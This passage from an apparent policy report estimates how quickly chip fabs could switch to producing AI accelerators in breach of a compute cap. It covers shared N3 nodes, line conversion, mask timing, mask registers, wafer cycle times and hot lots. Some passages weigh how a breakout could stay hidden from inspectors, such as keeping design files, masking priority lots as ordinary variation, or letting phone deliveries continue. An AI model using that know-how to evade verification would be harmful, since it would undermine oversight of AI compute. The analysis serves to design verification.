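The industry already treats N3 wafers as largely interchangeable. Chiam and colleagues expect weak phone sales to free up N3 wafers for accelerators, and calculate how many more Rubins and TPUs TSMC could make with them. During the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (July 2026), an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, about the balance between general-purpose processors and accelerators. Wei replied that they all use "the same kind of leading-edge technologies" and that TSMC works with customers on how to divide the wafers.

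But an assessor has to match the exact version of a node, not just its name. N3B, the first version of N3, had yield problems, and its successor N3E uses fewer EUV layers. A layout drawn for one doesn't follow the design rules of the other.

If AI takes 86% of N3 output in 2027, as forecast, most N3 lines will have made AI chips by the time a cap could take effect, and many will have made accelerators. A fab that then switched to phone chips would still have engineers who knew the recipes, and perhaps the old mask sets in storage. Unless the agreement required the owners to destroy or seal those masks, the fab could skip design and mask-making and start processing accelerator wafers.

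### A neighbouring node

Two years earlier, an N3 fab making phone chips would have been further from making accelerators. In April 2024, most accelerators were still on 5- or 4-nanometre processes, one generation behind the newest phones, as Wei confirmed in TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). An assessment of how far apart the two chips are therefore goes out of date as products move between nodes.

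TSMC has been converting N5 capacity to N3 for commercial reasons, and its investor calls are the best public evidence of how hard that is. In January 2024, TSMC said it planned to use N5 tools (machines) to support some of its N3 output, with most of the conversion in the second half of 2024 (Insider Monkey, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*).

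TSMC expected the work to lower its gross margin by 1 to 2 percentage points in that half-year, which its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, calls a one-time effect in Insider Monkey's transcript. The company was forecasting revenue of about 20 billion dollars for the second quarter of 2024. At that rate, 1 to 2 points would come to 400 to 800 million dollars over two quarters, or somewhat more if sales grew as the company expected. This probably leaves out much of the price of any new machines, which companies spread over several years. Even so, the sum is small beside the 28 to 32 billion dollars TSMC planned to invest in 2024.

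The conversion is fairly cheap because most of the machines can stay. In TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Wei said that N7, N5, N3 and the coming N2 share about 85 to 90% of their tools. He said that moving capacity between them was "not free" but that the shared tools made it much easier.

That percentage could mislead an assessor. Wei didn't say whether he was counting machines or their value, or which machines make up the other 10 to 15%. N3 uses EUV for more layers than N5 does, and the original N7 used none, so the missing machines may include EUV scanners, which are the most expensive and hardest to obtain in the fab. Without extra scanners, a converted line would finish fewer wafers because each wafer would need more exposures.

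Location also matters. Wei said on TSMC's April 2024 call that the N5 and N3 fabs are adjacent and connected, and warned that not every node can do the same. He also said TSMC had no solid plan to convert N7 capacity to N5, mainly because he expected N7 demand to recover. Fifteen months later, he said N7 capacity was supporting N5, which was overbooked.

The two statements don't necessarily conflict. "Supporting" may mean that some N5 wafers are sent to the N7 fab for certain steps, without any change to the machines there. Chiam and colleagues describe a similar practice at N3, where TSMC sends some process layers to other fabs to free up capacity. Inspectors who monitored only the buildings listed as N3 could miss part of the work on an N3 wafer.

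TSMC hasn't said how long it takes to convert one line. Its plan for 2024 suggests that most of the first batch would take about six months, after at least several months of preparation. It probably did the work roughly when it intended, since StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2024 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2024), a bilingual transcript of the next quarter's call, lists conversion costs among the pressures on third-quarter margins. TSMC was still converting N5 tools in Taiwan in July 2026, two and a half years after it announced the plan, but it had good reason to convert gradually because N5 was itself short of capacity. A government in a hurry could convert faster by shutting the whole N5 line at once and accepting the loss of its output.

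A party that wants accelerators quickly may not need to convert its fab. Nvidia makes its Blackwell accelerators on 4NP, which belongs to the N5 family, and Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026. An N5 fab restricted to permitted chips could start on a Blackwell-class accelerator as soon as it had the masks. Converting to N3 would take months longer but produce a better chip. An assessor should therefore compare the permitted chip with the best accelerator already designed for the fab's current node, even if it is a generation old.

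### A different kind of fab

Most of the world's fabs make neither phone processors nor accelerators. Some make mature logic, such as the controllers in cars and appliances, and others make memory.

The oldest fabs would be almost useless in a breakout. TSMC is winding down two of them, Fab 2 and Fab 5, which process 6-inch and 8-inch wafers. Advanced chips are made on 12-inch wafers, which the machines in these fabs can't hold. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company would use the freed space to support its leading-edge business, so it evidently wants these plants for their floor area.

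A more recent mature fab, such as one making 28-nanometre chips on 12-inch wafers, could keep more of its equipment, including many of its cleaning, heating and measuring machines. But it has no EUV scanners, and because it makes flat transistors, it may also lack machines precise enough to etch silicon into fins.

The newest memory fabs have EUV scanners, but they use them to make DRAM (ordinary working memory). A DRAM chip is mostly a dense grid of cells that store electric charge, with only a few layers of wiring on top. An advanced processor has more than a dozen wiring layers, so a memory fab would need many more machines for depositing and polishing metal, along with a process for making fast transistors. In a breakout, the owner would do better to keep the fab making memory, since accelerators need HBM.

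Samsung once converted a flash-memory line in Austin, Texas, to 28-nanometre logic. It announced the plan in August 2012, with a budget of about 4 billion dollars and production due to begin in the second half of 2013. That is roughly a year, but Samsung already ran the process elsewhere and needed no EUV machines.

New fabs are a better guide to a leading-edge refit. Wei told investors on TSMC's April 2026 call that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring up to full output. He had an incentive to stress the difficulty because he was answering questions about competitors, but TSMC's own schedule isn't much faster. The building for its second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, and the company expects volume production of N3 chips there in the second half of 2027. That leaves 15 to 20 months or more to install the machines and get them working together,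 for a company that already knows the process and has its suppliers in place.

A party that refitted an existing fab would already have a cleanroom, the filtered space where chips are made. Chiam and colleagues identify cleanroom space as the main obstacle to TSMC's expansion. The party would still have to clear out the old machines and obtain EUV scanners from ASML, the only supplier.

The wait would be far longer if the fab also had to develop the manufacturing process. On TSMC's July 2026 call, Wei said that developing a new technology, building capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. That figure is for a company working at the frontier, so a follower copying an older node might need less time. Either way, a refit is part of long-term preparation for a breakout.

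An unfinished fab needs more attention because its owner can change the plan before any machines arrive. In April 2024 TSMC planned to use its second fab in Japan for processes between 6 and 40 nanometres, with production by the end of 2027. Two years later it had switched to N3, with production in 2028. If an agreement exempted mature fabs, inspectors would have to keep checking what went into the new ones.

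### Could a cap permit only distant chips?

If phone processors are so close to accelerators, an agreement could bar them from advanced nodes. For example, it could allow phone and PC chips only on N7 and older processes and reserve the N5, N3 and N2 lines for the capped accelerators. A fab trying to break out from a permitted line would then have to start by changing its machines, not just its masks.

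This would force phone and PC makers to redesign their current chips, and Wei said in TSMC's July 2025 call that customers take one to two years to complete a new design. The new chips would also be larger and less efficient. TSMC expects A14, the generation after N2, to use 25 to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed. If earlier generations brought similar savings, moving back two generations, from N3 to N7, would roughly double the power a processor draws at the same speed (1/0.75² is about 1.8, and 1/0.7² about 2.0). A phone would then have a shorter battery life or a slower processor.

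The foundry would lose business too. N3 and N2 together brought in a third of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, though much of that came from AI chips that a cap might restrict anyway. SemiAnalysis assigns roughly 60% of N3 output in 2026 to AI, and phones and PC processors account for most of the rest.

Chiam and colleagues expect that customers who can't get enough N3 wafers will either sell their existing products for longer or move directly to N2. Accelerators are following them to N2, so the two kinds of chip will probably keep sharing a node.

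Even so, the rule might not delay a breakout by much. Closing an N3 line to phone chips leaves its machines in place, so its owner could restart it or, if some N3 lines stayed open for the permitted quota of accelerators, run more wafers on those. N7 isn't safely distant from accelerators either, since Nvidia used that node for its A100 in 2020. A party confined to N7 would need more chips for the same computing power, which raises N in the breakout formula, but it could start making them just as soon.

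To add a year or more, the agreement would have to require removing the EUV scanners or disabling them in a way that takes a long time to undo. Governments might consider that in an emergency, but they seem unlikely to agree to it in a deal whose appeal is that ordinary electronics stay available.

A less burdensome rule would restrict the design of permitted chips but not their process node. It could, for example, ban connections for HBM or set a maximum die size. Phone processors would easily comply, but some large server processors wouldn't. The rule wouldn't slow down a fab that decided to switch, because the new masks would still work in the existing machines. But it would help inspectors recognise the change from the masks, and it would prevent anyone from passing off a cut-down accelerator as a permitted chip.

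### What each case leaves to do

The table shows where each kind of fab would start. If a fab fits more than one row, the row with the least work remaining gives the safer estimate. A fab in any of the four rows would still need memory, packaging and testing, unless the party has prepared those as well.

| Case | Example | Change needed in the plant | Steps skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same die, two versions | Nvidia's H20 and H100 | Different test settings, and sometimes different memory | Design, tapeout and masks, plus wafer processing for dies already made |
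| Different design, same node | Apple's phone processors and Nvidia's Rubin on N3 | New mask set and adjusted recipes | Machine installation, plus design and masks if the party already has them |
| Neighbouring node | TSMC's N5 capacity converted to N3 | Perhaps 10–15% of the machines, plus new masks and recipes | Construction and most machine installation |
| Different kind of fab | Samsung's flash-memory line in Austin converted to logic | Many new machines and a different manufacturing process | Construction, if the building is suitable |

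## Timing the design and the masks

If a fab already runs the right node, getting a finished design and its masks can take anywhere from an afternoon to two years, depending on what the party prepared before breaking the agreement.

| Starting point | Time until accelerator wafers can start | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A mask set in the fab's store | Hours to about two weeks | Usual practice, plus the time to replace a damaged mask |
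| A finished design for this node, but no masks | About one to six weeks | Surveys of mask makers |
| No design for this node | A few months to two years or more | Statements by foundries, plus estimates |

These ranges are estimates from commercial practice. A company that pays tens of millions of dollars for a mask set has reason to be careful, but a government in a hurry might take more risks.

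If the masks are in storage, the fab mainly has to check them for dirt and wear. *TSMC Manufacturing Update*, an article by AnandTech, reported that early EUV masks wore out notably sooner than the older kind, though TSMC expected the gap to close in 2021. If one mask in an old set is unusable, the fab has to wait about 12 days for a replacement, based on the survey figures below.

### From tapeout to a usable mask

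Before tapeout, designers run a last round of checks on the layout, called signoff. Software confirms that the layout follows the foundry's design rules, that the wiring matches the intended circuit, and that signals and power arrive where they should. The design rules can fill more than 1,000 pages, according to *The EDA Primer*, a SemiAnalysis guide to chip design (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). In the table, a finished design is one that has passed signoff.

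The foundry then has to alter the pattern, because light doesn't reproduce a mask exactly. Corners come out rounded and lines too short. Software predicts how each shape will print, distorts it to compensate, and adds lines that are too thin to print but sharpen the shapes beside them. This step, called optical proximity correction, takes a lot of computing because a dense layer can have billions of shapes. In 2023 Nvidia claimed that its cuLitho software, which does the calculation on accelerators, could cut the processing for one mask from two weeks to one night. This is a vendor's claim, but it gives a rough range for how long the step takes.

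Next, the mask shop converts the corrected pattern into instructions for its writing machine, which uses an electron beam to draw the pattern on a coated plate called a blank. Shops use multi-beam machines for the most demanding masks. Mask makers surveyed by the eBeam Initiative (2020), an industry group, reported an average writing time of 12.14 hours per mask on these machines. The shop then etches, cleans, and inspects the plate, repairs any defects it can, and delivers the mask to the fab.

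The group's 2017 survey, described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*, put the average turnaround at nearly 12 days for a 7- or 10-nanometre mask, twice as long as for a 28-nanometre one. Preparing the data took about 21 hours of that. By 2019 the average was 11 days, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Preparing the data and writing the mask together take less than a day and a half, so much of the turnaround is probably queueing, inspection and repair. A foundry that put one mask set ahead of all its other work might get the first masks in about a week.

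Both turnaround surveys predate high-volume production on N5 and N3, and EUV masks may take longer to make. In an eBeam Initiative (2022) survey, 70% of industry experts expected that EUV masks would still take longer in 2024 than the most advanced non-EUV masks.

The 2017 survey found an average of 76 masks in a set for 7- to 10-nanometre chips. Cadence, a design-software company, estimated about 75 for N5 from a TSMC chart without absolute numbers. The total stopped rising because one EUV mask replaces several older ones. TSMC doesn't seem to have published a total for N3. Van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* reports that the number of EUV layers rose from at most 14 on N5 to more than 20 on N3. SemiAnalysis put the first version of N3 at about 25 EUV layers.

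Mask shops can work on many masks at once, so a set of 75 takes less than 75 times as long as one mask. With 20 EUV masks at 12 hours each, one writing machine would need 10 days and five machines would need two. Failed masks are a bigger problem, since about 91% of EUV masks came out usable in 2020. If failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed the first time is 0.91^20, or about 15%, and the shop should expect to remake one or two. Yields have probably improved since then, and a shop could also write spares in advance.

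```
Ordinary case:  correction overnight + masks 12 days             = about 2 weeks
Slow case:      correction 14 days + masks 12 + remakes 12 days  = about 5-6 weeks
```

The fab can start wafers when the masks for the lowest layers arrive, and the mask shop can finish the upper wiring masks while those wafers move through the fab. But the fab needs many of the EUV masks early, because they print the transistors and the finest wiring just above them.

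Wong and colleagues say that the time from tapeout to first silicon is typically 8 to 12 weeks. Elsewhere they give three to four months for fabrication alone, so the shorter figure may be for priority wafers or a simpler process. On either figure, making the masks takes less time than processing the wafers.

### Why the first chips are rarely for sale

The first chips made from a new design are called first silicon, or A0. Wong and colleagues write that A0 rarely goes into production. Engineers test it for weeks or months, find faults that simulation missed, and order a corrected version, called a respin, which needs at least some new masks.

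A respin is much faster if the fault is in the upper wiring, which can have up to 19 metal layers in a high-performance AI processor. Designers can then keep the transistor masks and replace only a few of the others. The fab can also set aside some wafers once their transistors are complete and finish them with the new masks, so it doesn't have to start the corrected chips from blank wafers. Designers often scatter spare circuits across the die so that they can fix a logic error by rewiring. A change to the transistors usually requires a nearly complete new mask set, another round of checks, and new wafers processed from the beginning.

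Few projects avoid respins. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey by Siemens EDA, which sells design software, 5% of participants working on custom chips reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024.

These figures probably overstate the delay in a breakout. Companies reject first silicon for many reasons, including low yield, high power use and doubts about reliability over years of service. A party that wants a few thousand working accelerators could tolerate most of these problems, use software to avoid the faulty parts, and throw away the dies that don't work. But some first silicon doesn't start up at all. An assessor should therefore ask whether anyone has already manufactured the design. If the party is using the layout of an accelerator that has sold in volume, the risk of a respin is close to zero. With an untried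 design, it would be prudent to allow for a respin, which could add about three months, plus the time to find the fault.

### Nvidia's change to a Blackwell mask

Nvidia had to change a mask for its Blackwell accelerators in 2024. On an earnings call that May, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter, according to Quartz. Nvidia's second quarter ended on 28 July. In August, before Nvidia had confirmed a problem, The Information reported a design flaw, according to Fortune (2024).

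On 28 August, Nvidia told the US financial regulator that it had changed the Blackwell mask "to improve production yield" and had written down the value of low-yielding Blackwell material (*Form 8-K*, 2024). It had shipped only samples in the second quarter and planned to start the production ramp in the fourth. Huang told investors the same day that the mask change was complete and had required no functional changes (*Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024). In October, Reuters reported him as saying that the flaw was Nvidia's fault and that the chip "was functional, but the design flaw caused the yield to be low". Nvidia (2024) said on its 20 November call that Blackwell was in full production.

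Nvidia said the chip was in full production no more than 12 weeks after it said the mask change was complete. That interval covers wafer production and packaging, as well as any remaining work on the masks. Nvidia didn't say when it found the flaw, when it ordered the new mask, or which layer it changed. Huang's remark about functional changes is consistent with a fix to the wiring but doesn't prove it. Production shipments came at least three months later than Huang had suggested in May.

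A party breaking a cap might not have waited for the main production ramp. Nvidia shipped 13,000 Blackwell samples before that ramp, in its third quarter, which ended in October. It didn't say whether they came from the old mask or the new one. These were samples by the standard of Nvidia's sales, but 13,000 of the most powerful accelerators available would make a large training cluster. An assessor who starts counting only at volume production could miss them.

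### Moving a design to another process

A party without a design for its own fab almost certainly couldn't get a working chip by printing another foundry's layout unchanged. The layout is built from that foundry's standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits drawn for one process, and the party's own fab would make different transistors and wires.

A party that moves a chip design to a new foundry can keep the code that describes what the chip does. Its engineers have to turn that code into the new foundry's cells, place and connect them, and repeat the timing work and signoff. They also need the foundry's process design kit, a confidential package of rules and models for the design software. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the code in most modern systems-on-chip is custom, and the rest comes from earlier projects or licensed blocks. Some of those blocks, such as memory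 interfaces, depend heavily on the process, so the party would have to find or design new versions.

In 2015 Samsung and TSMC both made Apple's A9 phone processor, but from separate layouts. Samsung's die was about 96 square millimetres and TSMC's about 105. Apple had planned to use both foundries from the start, so the A9 shows that a second layout is feasible, but not how long it takes to port a design from one foundry to another.

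Moving a design between process nodes in the same family is easier. TSMC says a customer can move an N7 design to N6 by taping it out again with the die size unchanged. N4's design rules are also compatible with N5's, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. Such a move would probably need no more than a few months of checking and mask-making.

There don't seem to be any published measurements of how long harder ports take. TSMC's chief executive gave one to two years for a new design, which is a reasonable upper guide because a port keeps the architecture and most of the code. For an accelerator, about 6 to 18 months seems plausible. The lower end would require an experienced team and all the licensed blocks. A team that had never designed an accelerator would probably need more than two years to design one from scratch.

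The process must also be ready for designers. According to Wong and colleagues' timeline, Intel released the production version of the design kit for its 18A process in July 2024 and launched its first 18A processors in January 2026. The launch came 18 months after the kit's release, even though outside customers had been working with early versions since 2022.

### Have AI tools made design faster?

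Vendors say AI will save designers a lot of time, but there is little measured evidence that it has shortened whole projects. Siemens presented the fall in first-silicon success as "astonishing and shocking" while promoting its own AI agents for checking designs, according to Flaherty in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. The company benefits commercially if the problem looks serious and its agents look effective.

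Siemens EDA's 2026 survey found that most projects were behind schedule and that verification, the work of proving that a design does what it should, took roughly half of project time. Engineers were using AI to write tests, find bugs and choose which checks to repeat, but the survey didn't report a measured saving in project time. The sample had 320 participants working on custom chips, so 5% of them is only about 16 people. The comparison with the 2024 survey is fairly sound because both recruited people in the same way, but earlier surveys used a different method.

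AI tools may still be helping, because chips are also getting harder to design and projects might have been even later without AI. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by roughly 50% a year, against 20% for designers' productivity. They think AI is already speeding up early design choices, where software can score each option automatically. AI systems have also improved quickly since companies began the projects in the survey. An estimate of one to two years for a new design could therefore become too long within the life of an agreement, so an assessor should check it against recent tapeouts every year.

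Faster design would help only a party that lacked a finished layout. Faster pattern correction might save up to two weeks. Neither would speed up the writing of masks by electron beam.

### What an observer could see

A new accelerator design is hard to hide completely because it needs hundreds of engineers, large amounts of computing, and software that comes mainly from three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Each full set of tests on a complex chip can take thousands of processor-hours, and some designers rent cloud computers for the busiest weeks before tapeout. Software suppliers, cloud companies and firms that license memory interfaces might notice a project of this size. Governments could also cut off the software, as the United States did to China for about six weeks in 2025. But designing an accelerator may be legal under the agreement, and the same signs would appear if a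 company were designing a permitted server processor.

Once the design is finished, there is much less to see. A leading foundry constantly corrects patterns and makes masks for many customers, so one more set would hardly change its use of computers or electricity. Orders to independent mask shops would be a useful sign, but foundries often make their own masks for the most advanced nodes. TSMC's annual report for 2020 lists mask making as part of its own development work on 2-nanometre chips, and Samsung and Intel also have mask shops. When a foundry makes its own masks, the design company sends its file electronically and the masks may never leave the foundry's site.

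### Would a mask register work?

The international register of EUV masks that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would probably be small enough to manage. Eleven mask makers reported 599,536 masks in the 2019 survey, and only 2,789 were for EUV. The EUV total must be much higher now that N3 needs more than 20 EUV masks for each design, but a register limited to EUV would still leave out most of the world's masks.

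If a foundry owns the mask shop, the register can't rely on the shop's invoices or declarations, so inspectors would need access to the shop. They could count the blanks going in and compare them with the finished and scrapped masks, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Hoya and AGC, both Japanese, supply most EUV blanks, so their sales records would provide an outside check. Inspectors could also check the log of each mask-writing machine. *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024) found that 95% of the experts surveyed think EUV masks need multi-beam writers, which few companies make.

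Inspectors would also have to know what a mask prints, and foundries would resist showing them customers' designs in detail. A rough look might be enough for many chips. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, so a mask for a phone processor usually repeats the same small die several times, while the largest accelerator dies fill the whole area. This test would also flag some large server processors, and it might miss an accelerator made of several small dies, such as AMD's MI455X, which divides its logic among 12.

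A mask register also wouldn't reveal that a fab was exceeding a legal quota with the masks it already has. A scanner that prints 100 wafers an hour could print about 70,000 wafers a month with one mask, so inspectors would have to count wafers. A register of only EUV masks would not cover accelerators made on the original N7, which uses no EUV masks.

The foundry would have received the accelerator's finished layout as a computer file, and nobody can verify that it has deleted every copy. Even if inspectors watched a converted fab destroy its accelerator masks, the foundry could replace them in about one to six weeks if it had kept a copy.

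## Timing the wafers in the fab

A batch of accelerator wafers on N5 or N3 normally spends three to four months in the fab, several times as long as it takes to make the masks. It spends most of that time waiting for machines. An owner who gives the accelerators priority, or stops making phone chips, could probably get the first wafers out in about seven weeks.

### Layers times days

Cycle time is the time between a lot entering the fab and leaving it finished. Engineers estimate it with a simple rule:

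```
cycle time = mask layers x days per layer
```

The rule works because every layer goes through much the same steps. An advanced logic wafer goes through 600 to 1,000 steps or more. In 2017 Semiconductor Engineering reported that fabs took 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average. The best managed 0.8, according to Robert Leachman, who studies chip manufacturing at the University of California, Berkeley. For a chip with 80 layers, that gives:

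| Pace | Days per layer | Time for 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Best fabs | 0.8 | 64 days |
| Faster average | 1 | 80 days |
| Slower average | 1.5 | 120 days |

Other estimates are slower. An engineer's explainer on EmbeddedRelated includes several, among them 1.5 to 2 days per layer from a 2019 presentation and an average of 2.5 days from a 2010 survey. The explainer's own estimate is 1 to 2 days, with the upper end more likely. At 2 days per layer, 80 layers would take more than five months.

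The 2017 forecasts of layer counts have proved less accurate than the 2017 estimate of days per layer. The forecast for a 5-nanometre chip made without EUV was 100 layers, but TSMC used EUV, and its N5 process needs only about 75 masks. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*, from October 2021, put the N5 cycle time at about three months. Ninety days for 75 layers is 1.2 days per layer, so the 2017 estimate still seems about right.

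The same article described the cycle time on N3 as "much higher" but gave no number, and the remark is a weak guide to N3 today. It predates volume production on N3, and cycle times usually fall as a process matures. TSMC's later N3E version also uses fewer EUV layers than the original N3.

More recent estimates mostly fall between three and five months. Wong and colleagues give three to four months for fabrication. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group quoted by EmbeddedRelated, said in 2021 that advanced processes could take 14 to 20 weeks. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* gives a total of four to six months for fabrication and packaging. If packaging and testing take the six weeks the association allows, fabrication takes two and a half to four and a half months.

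These figures are all estimates, because foundries keep their cycle times secret. A reasonable estimate for an ordinary lot on N5 or N3 is three to four months. The calculations below use 120 days, at the slow end of that range.

### Why wafers spend so long waiting

A scanner may need only a minute to expose one wafer, but the wafers in a lot travel together, so the first can't leave until the last is done. Leachman said a lot might spend 45 minutes at the scanner for that reason. The lot then queues for the next machine, where it may have to wait for other lots ahead of it, for a repair, or, if the machine is a furnace, for enough lots to heat together. It returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, and it can wait at each visit.

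Queues grow slowly at first and then very fast as machines approach full use, because a machine that is busy almost all day has little spare time to clear the backlog after a breakdown. Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very low utilisation can run at close to the raw processing time, and that queues lengthen as utilisation rises.

A standard approximation from queueing theory shows the shape of the curve. For a group of m identical machines that are busy a fraction u of the time, with highly irregular arrivals and processing times:

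```
waiting time / processing time = u^( sqrt(2(m+1)) - 1 ) / ( m * (1 - u) )
```

The table applies it to groups of ten machines. The last column assumes that the cycle time is 120 days at 97% utilisation.

| Utilisation | Days of waiting per day of processing | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 37 days |
| 90% | 0.7 | 51 days |
| 95% | 1.7 | 80 days |
| 97% | 3.0 | 120 days |

In this model, cutting the fab's output by 7% (97% to 90%) more than halves the cycle time. Cycle time would fall less in a real fab, because the model treats every group of machines as equally busy. Usually only a few groups, often the scanners, are close to full, and the rest already have short queues.

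Owners accept the queues because idle machines are expensive. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2021 that each N3 wafer needed 30 to 35 EUV exposures, so ten EUV machines costing $150 million each could handle only about 15,000 wafers a month. At that rate, a fab starting 40,000 wafers a month would need about 27 machines. S&P Global (2026) put utilisation of TSMC's fabs at 96.6% in the second quarter of 2026. This company-wide figure doesn't show how busy any one group of machines was, but it suggests that TSMC's queues are long.

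A party breaking a cap may care less about idle machines. In the breakout formula, L + N/r, lower utilisation cuts the latency L by weeks and the throughput r by a few per cent. This helps if the party wants its first few thousand accelerators quickly, but for a very large N it would do better to keep the machines busy.

### The wafers already in the line

Cutting the number of new wafers doesn't shorten the queues at once, because the fab is still full of old ones. Little's law gives their number:

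```
wafers in process = starts per month x months in the fab

40,000 x 4 = 160,000 wafers, or 6,400 lots of 25
```

The law holds for any line in a steady state, however complicated the route through it. A fab that switches from phone processors to accelerators would therefore start with about 160,000 phone wafers in the line, ranging from nearly blank to nearly finished. The fab's owner could finish them, set them aside or scrap them.

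Finishing the phone wafers already in the fab is the least disruptive choice. The accelerator wafers follow them through at the normal pace, and the first ones come out after about four months. Phone processors keep leaving the fab during that time, so deliveries to phone makers wouldn't reveal the switch until it was nearly complete.

Setting the phone wafers aside is faster than finishing them. Queues would be short at almost every machine for the first accelerator lots, and the fab would have more machine time for them. The wafers in the line are half finished on average, so completing all 160,000 would take about as much machine time as making 80,000 new ones, or two months of the fab's output. The owner wouldn't gain all of that time, because the machines for the upper wiring would sit idle until the accelerators reached that stage.

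The owner might be able to pause the phone wafers and resume them later, but engineers would first need to move each lot to a safe stopping point. Some steps have to follow others within hours, before a bare surface corrodes or picks up dirt, and lots stopped between those steps would be lost.

Scrapping all the unfinished wafers would cost a lot, but not enough to deter a determined government. SemiAnalysis expected N3 wafers to sell for more than $20,000 each, and at that price 160,000 finished wafers would bring in $3.2 billion. The foundry would lose less than that, because half the work would still be undone. The bigger problem might be political, because phone makers would stop receiving processors almost immediately and would ask why.

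### Hot lots

A fab can hurry a few wafers through without emptying its line by making them a hot lot, which goes to the front of the queue at every machine. For the most urgent lots, often called super hot lots, the fab may keep the next machine free so that they never wait. It may also put fewer wafers in each lot, so that each wafer spends less time waiting for the others.

There are few public figures for the time saved. The clearest come from Rapidus, a Japanese foundry that competes with TSMC for customers. In the Hot Chips talk *Up and Running with Rapidus*, the company's chief executive, Koike (2025), gave 120 days for a standard lot in a conventional fab and 50 days for a super hot lot. Rapidus has a commercial interest in making conventional fabs look slow, so the 120 days may be too high.

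The 50 days roughly fit Wong and colleagues' 8 to 12 weeks from tapeout to first silicon. Subtracting two weeks for making the masks leaves 42 to 70 days in the fab, which is about what we would expect from Koike's figure if foundries normally hurry a customer's first wafers. For an 80-layer chip, 50 days is 0.6 days per layer, a little faster than the best average in the 2017 figures. So 50 days seems plausible for a small number of wafers.

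Chinese customers were willing to pay TSMC 40% more for super hot runs, according to industry sources cited by DIGITIMES. On a wafer that normally sells for $20,000, the premium would be $8,000. A party that owned the fab wouldn't pay this premium, but would lose money on the other lots it delayed.

Only a small share of a fab can have priority. By Little's law, if the number of starts and the number of wafers in the line stay the same, so does the average cycle time. Every day that a hot lot saves must come from the other lots. Suppose the average is 120 days and hot lots take 50:

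| Share of lots that are hot | Time for the other lots |
|---|---|
| 5% | 124 days |
| 10% | 128 days |
| 30% | 150 days |

At 5% the delay to other customers is small enough to pass for ordinary variation. At 30% those customers would certainly notice, and the hot lots would start to queue behind each other and take more than 50 days. Keeping machines free for hot lots also reduces the fab's total output, so the disruption is greater than the table suggests.

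Even a small share of a large fab's capacity can produce many accelerators. Five per cent of 40,000 wafer starts a month is 2,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 65 of the largest accelerator dies. If half of the dies work, the fab makes 65,000 working dies a month, enough for about 32,000 accelerators with two dies each, like Nvidia's Blackwell. At that yield, Nvidia's 13,000 early Blackwell samples would have needed about 800 wafers. The limit on hot lots therefore matters much less to a party that wants tens of thousands of accelerators than to one that wants millions.

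An open breakout could combine the two methods. The owner would set the phone wafers aside and start accelerator wafers in their place. The first of these would all move as fast as hot lots because no other wafers would be queued ahead of them, and they would be finished in perhaps seven weeks. Later lots would take longer as the line filled and queues built up again, up to the normal three to four months if the fab returned to full capacity.

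### Rapidus's promise of a faster fab

Rapidus says its own fab will be much faster than a conventional one for both kinds of lot. Koike gave these figures:

| | Standard lot | Super hot lot |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional fab | 120 days | 50 days |
| Rapidus's method | 50 days | 15 days |

*Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025), an article in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, reported the claim in the same terms. The slides label the numbers "in-house research data", so they are the company's target for its 2-nanometre process rather than measured production times.

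In conventional fabs, some machines process wafers one at a time and others, such as furnaces, process many together. Groups of wafers, called lots, wait until there are enough to fill a batch, and then several lots arrive at the next machine at once. Rapidus uses single-wafer machines for every step. It also moves wafers on an overhead grid, where each carrier can take its own route, instead of on rails that run in loops.

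In January 2024, another Rapidus executive showed a simulation in which the idea cut cycle time by 40% with ordinary lots of 25 wafers and by 60% with lots of 13 (Ishimaru 2024, *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*). The simulation came from a paper that Koike presented in 2000, when chips had far fewer layers. A 60% cut would turn 120 days into 48, close to the 50 days on Koike's slide. Rapidus may have set its target by applying this old result to a modern cycle time, although Koike's slides don't explain how it derived the target.

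A furnace that heats a hundred wafers together can process each batch slowly, but a single-wafer machine has to be very fast or the fab must buy many more of them. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warns that the lower throughput of some tools could lengthen production cycles and make the chips more expensive.

Rapidus's first test lot, which entered the fab on 16 June 2025, is the closest thing to a demonstration. Koike reported that wafer processing took 12 days, 18 hours and 44 minutes, and by 10 July the company had measurements from working transistors. This time isn't comparable with the 15-day target, because the results he showed were for individual transistors, which engineers can test without the dozen or more wiring layers that a processor needs. The fab was also almost empty, so the lot would have met few queues whatever machines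 it used.

Rapidus doesn't seem to have published a cycle time for a complete chip since then. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* noted in July 2026 that the company hadn't published a yield figure either. In November, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) described reports of trouble in turning the transistors into memory cells. SRAM is the fast memory built into almost every processor, and a fab can't make a useful accelerator without it.

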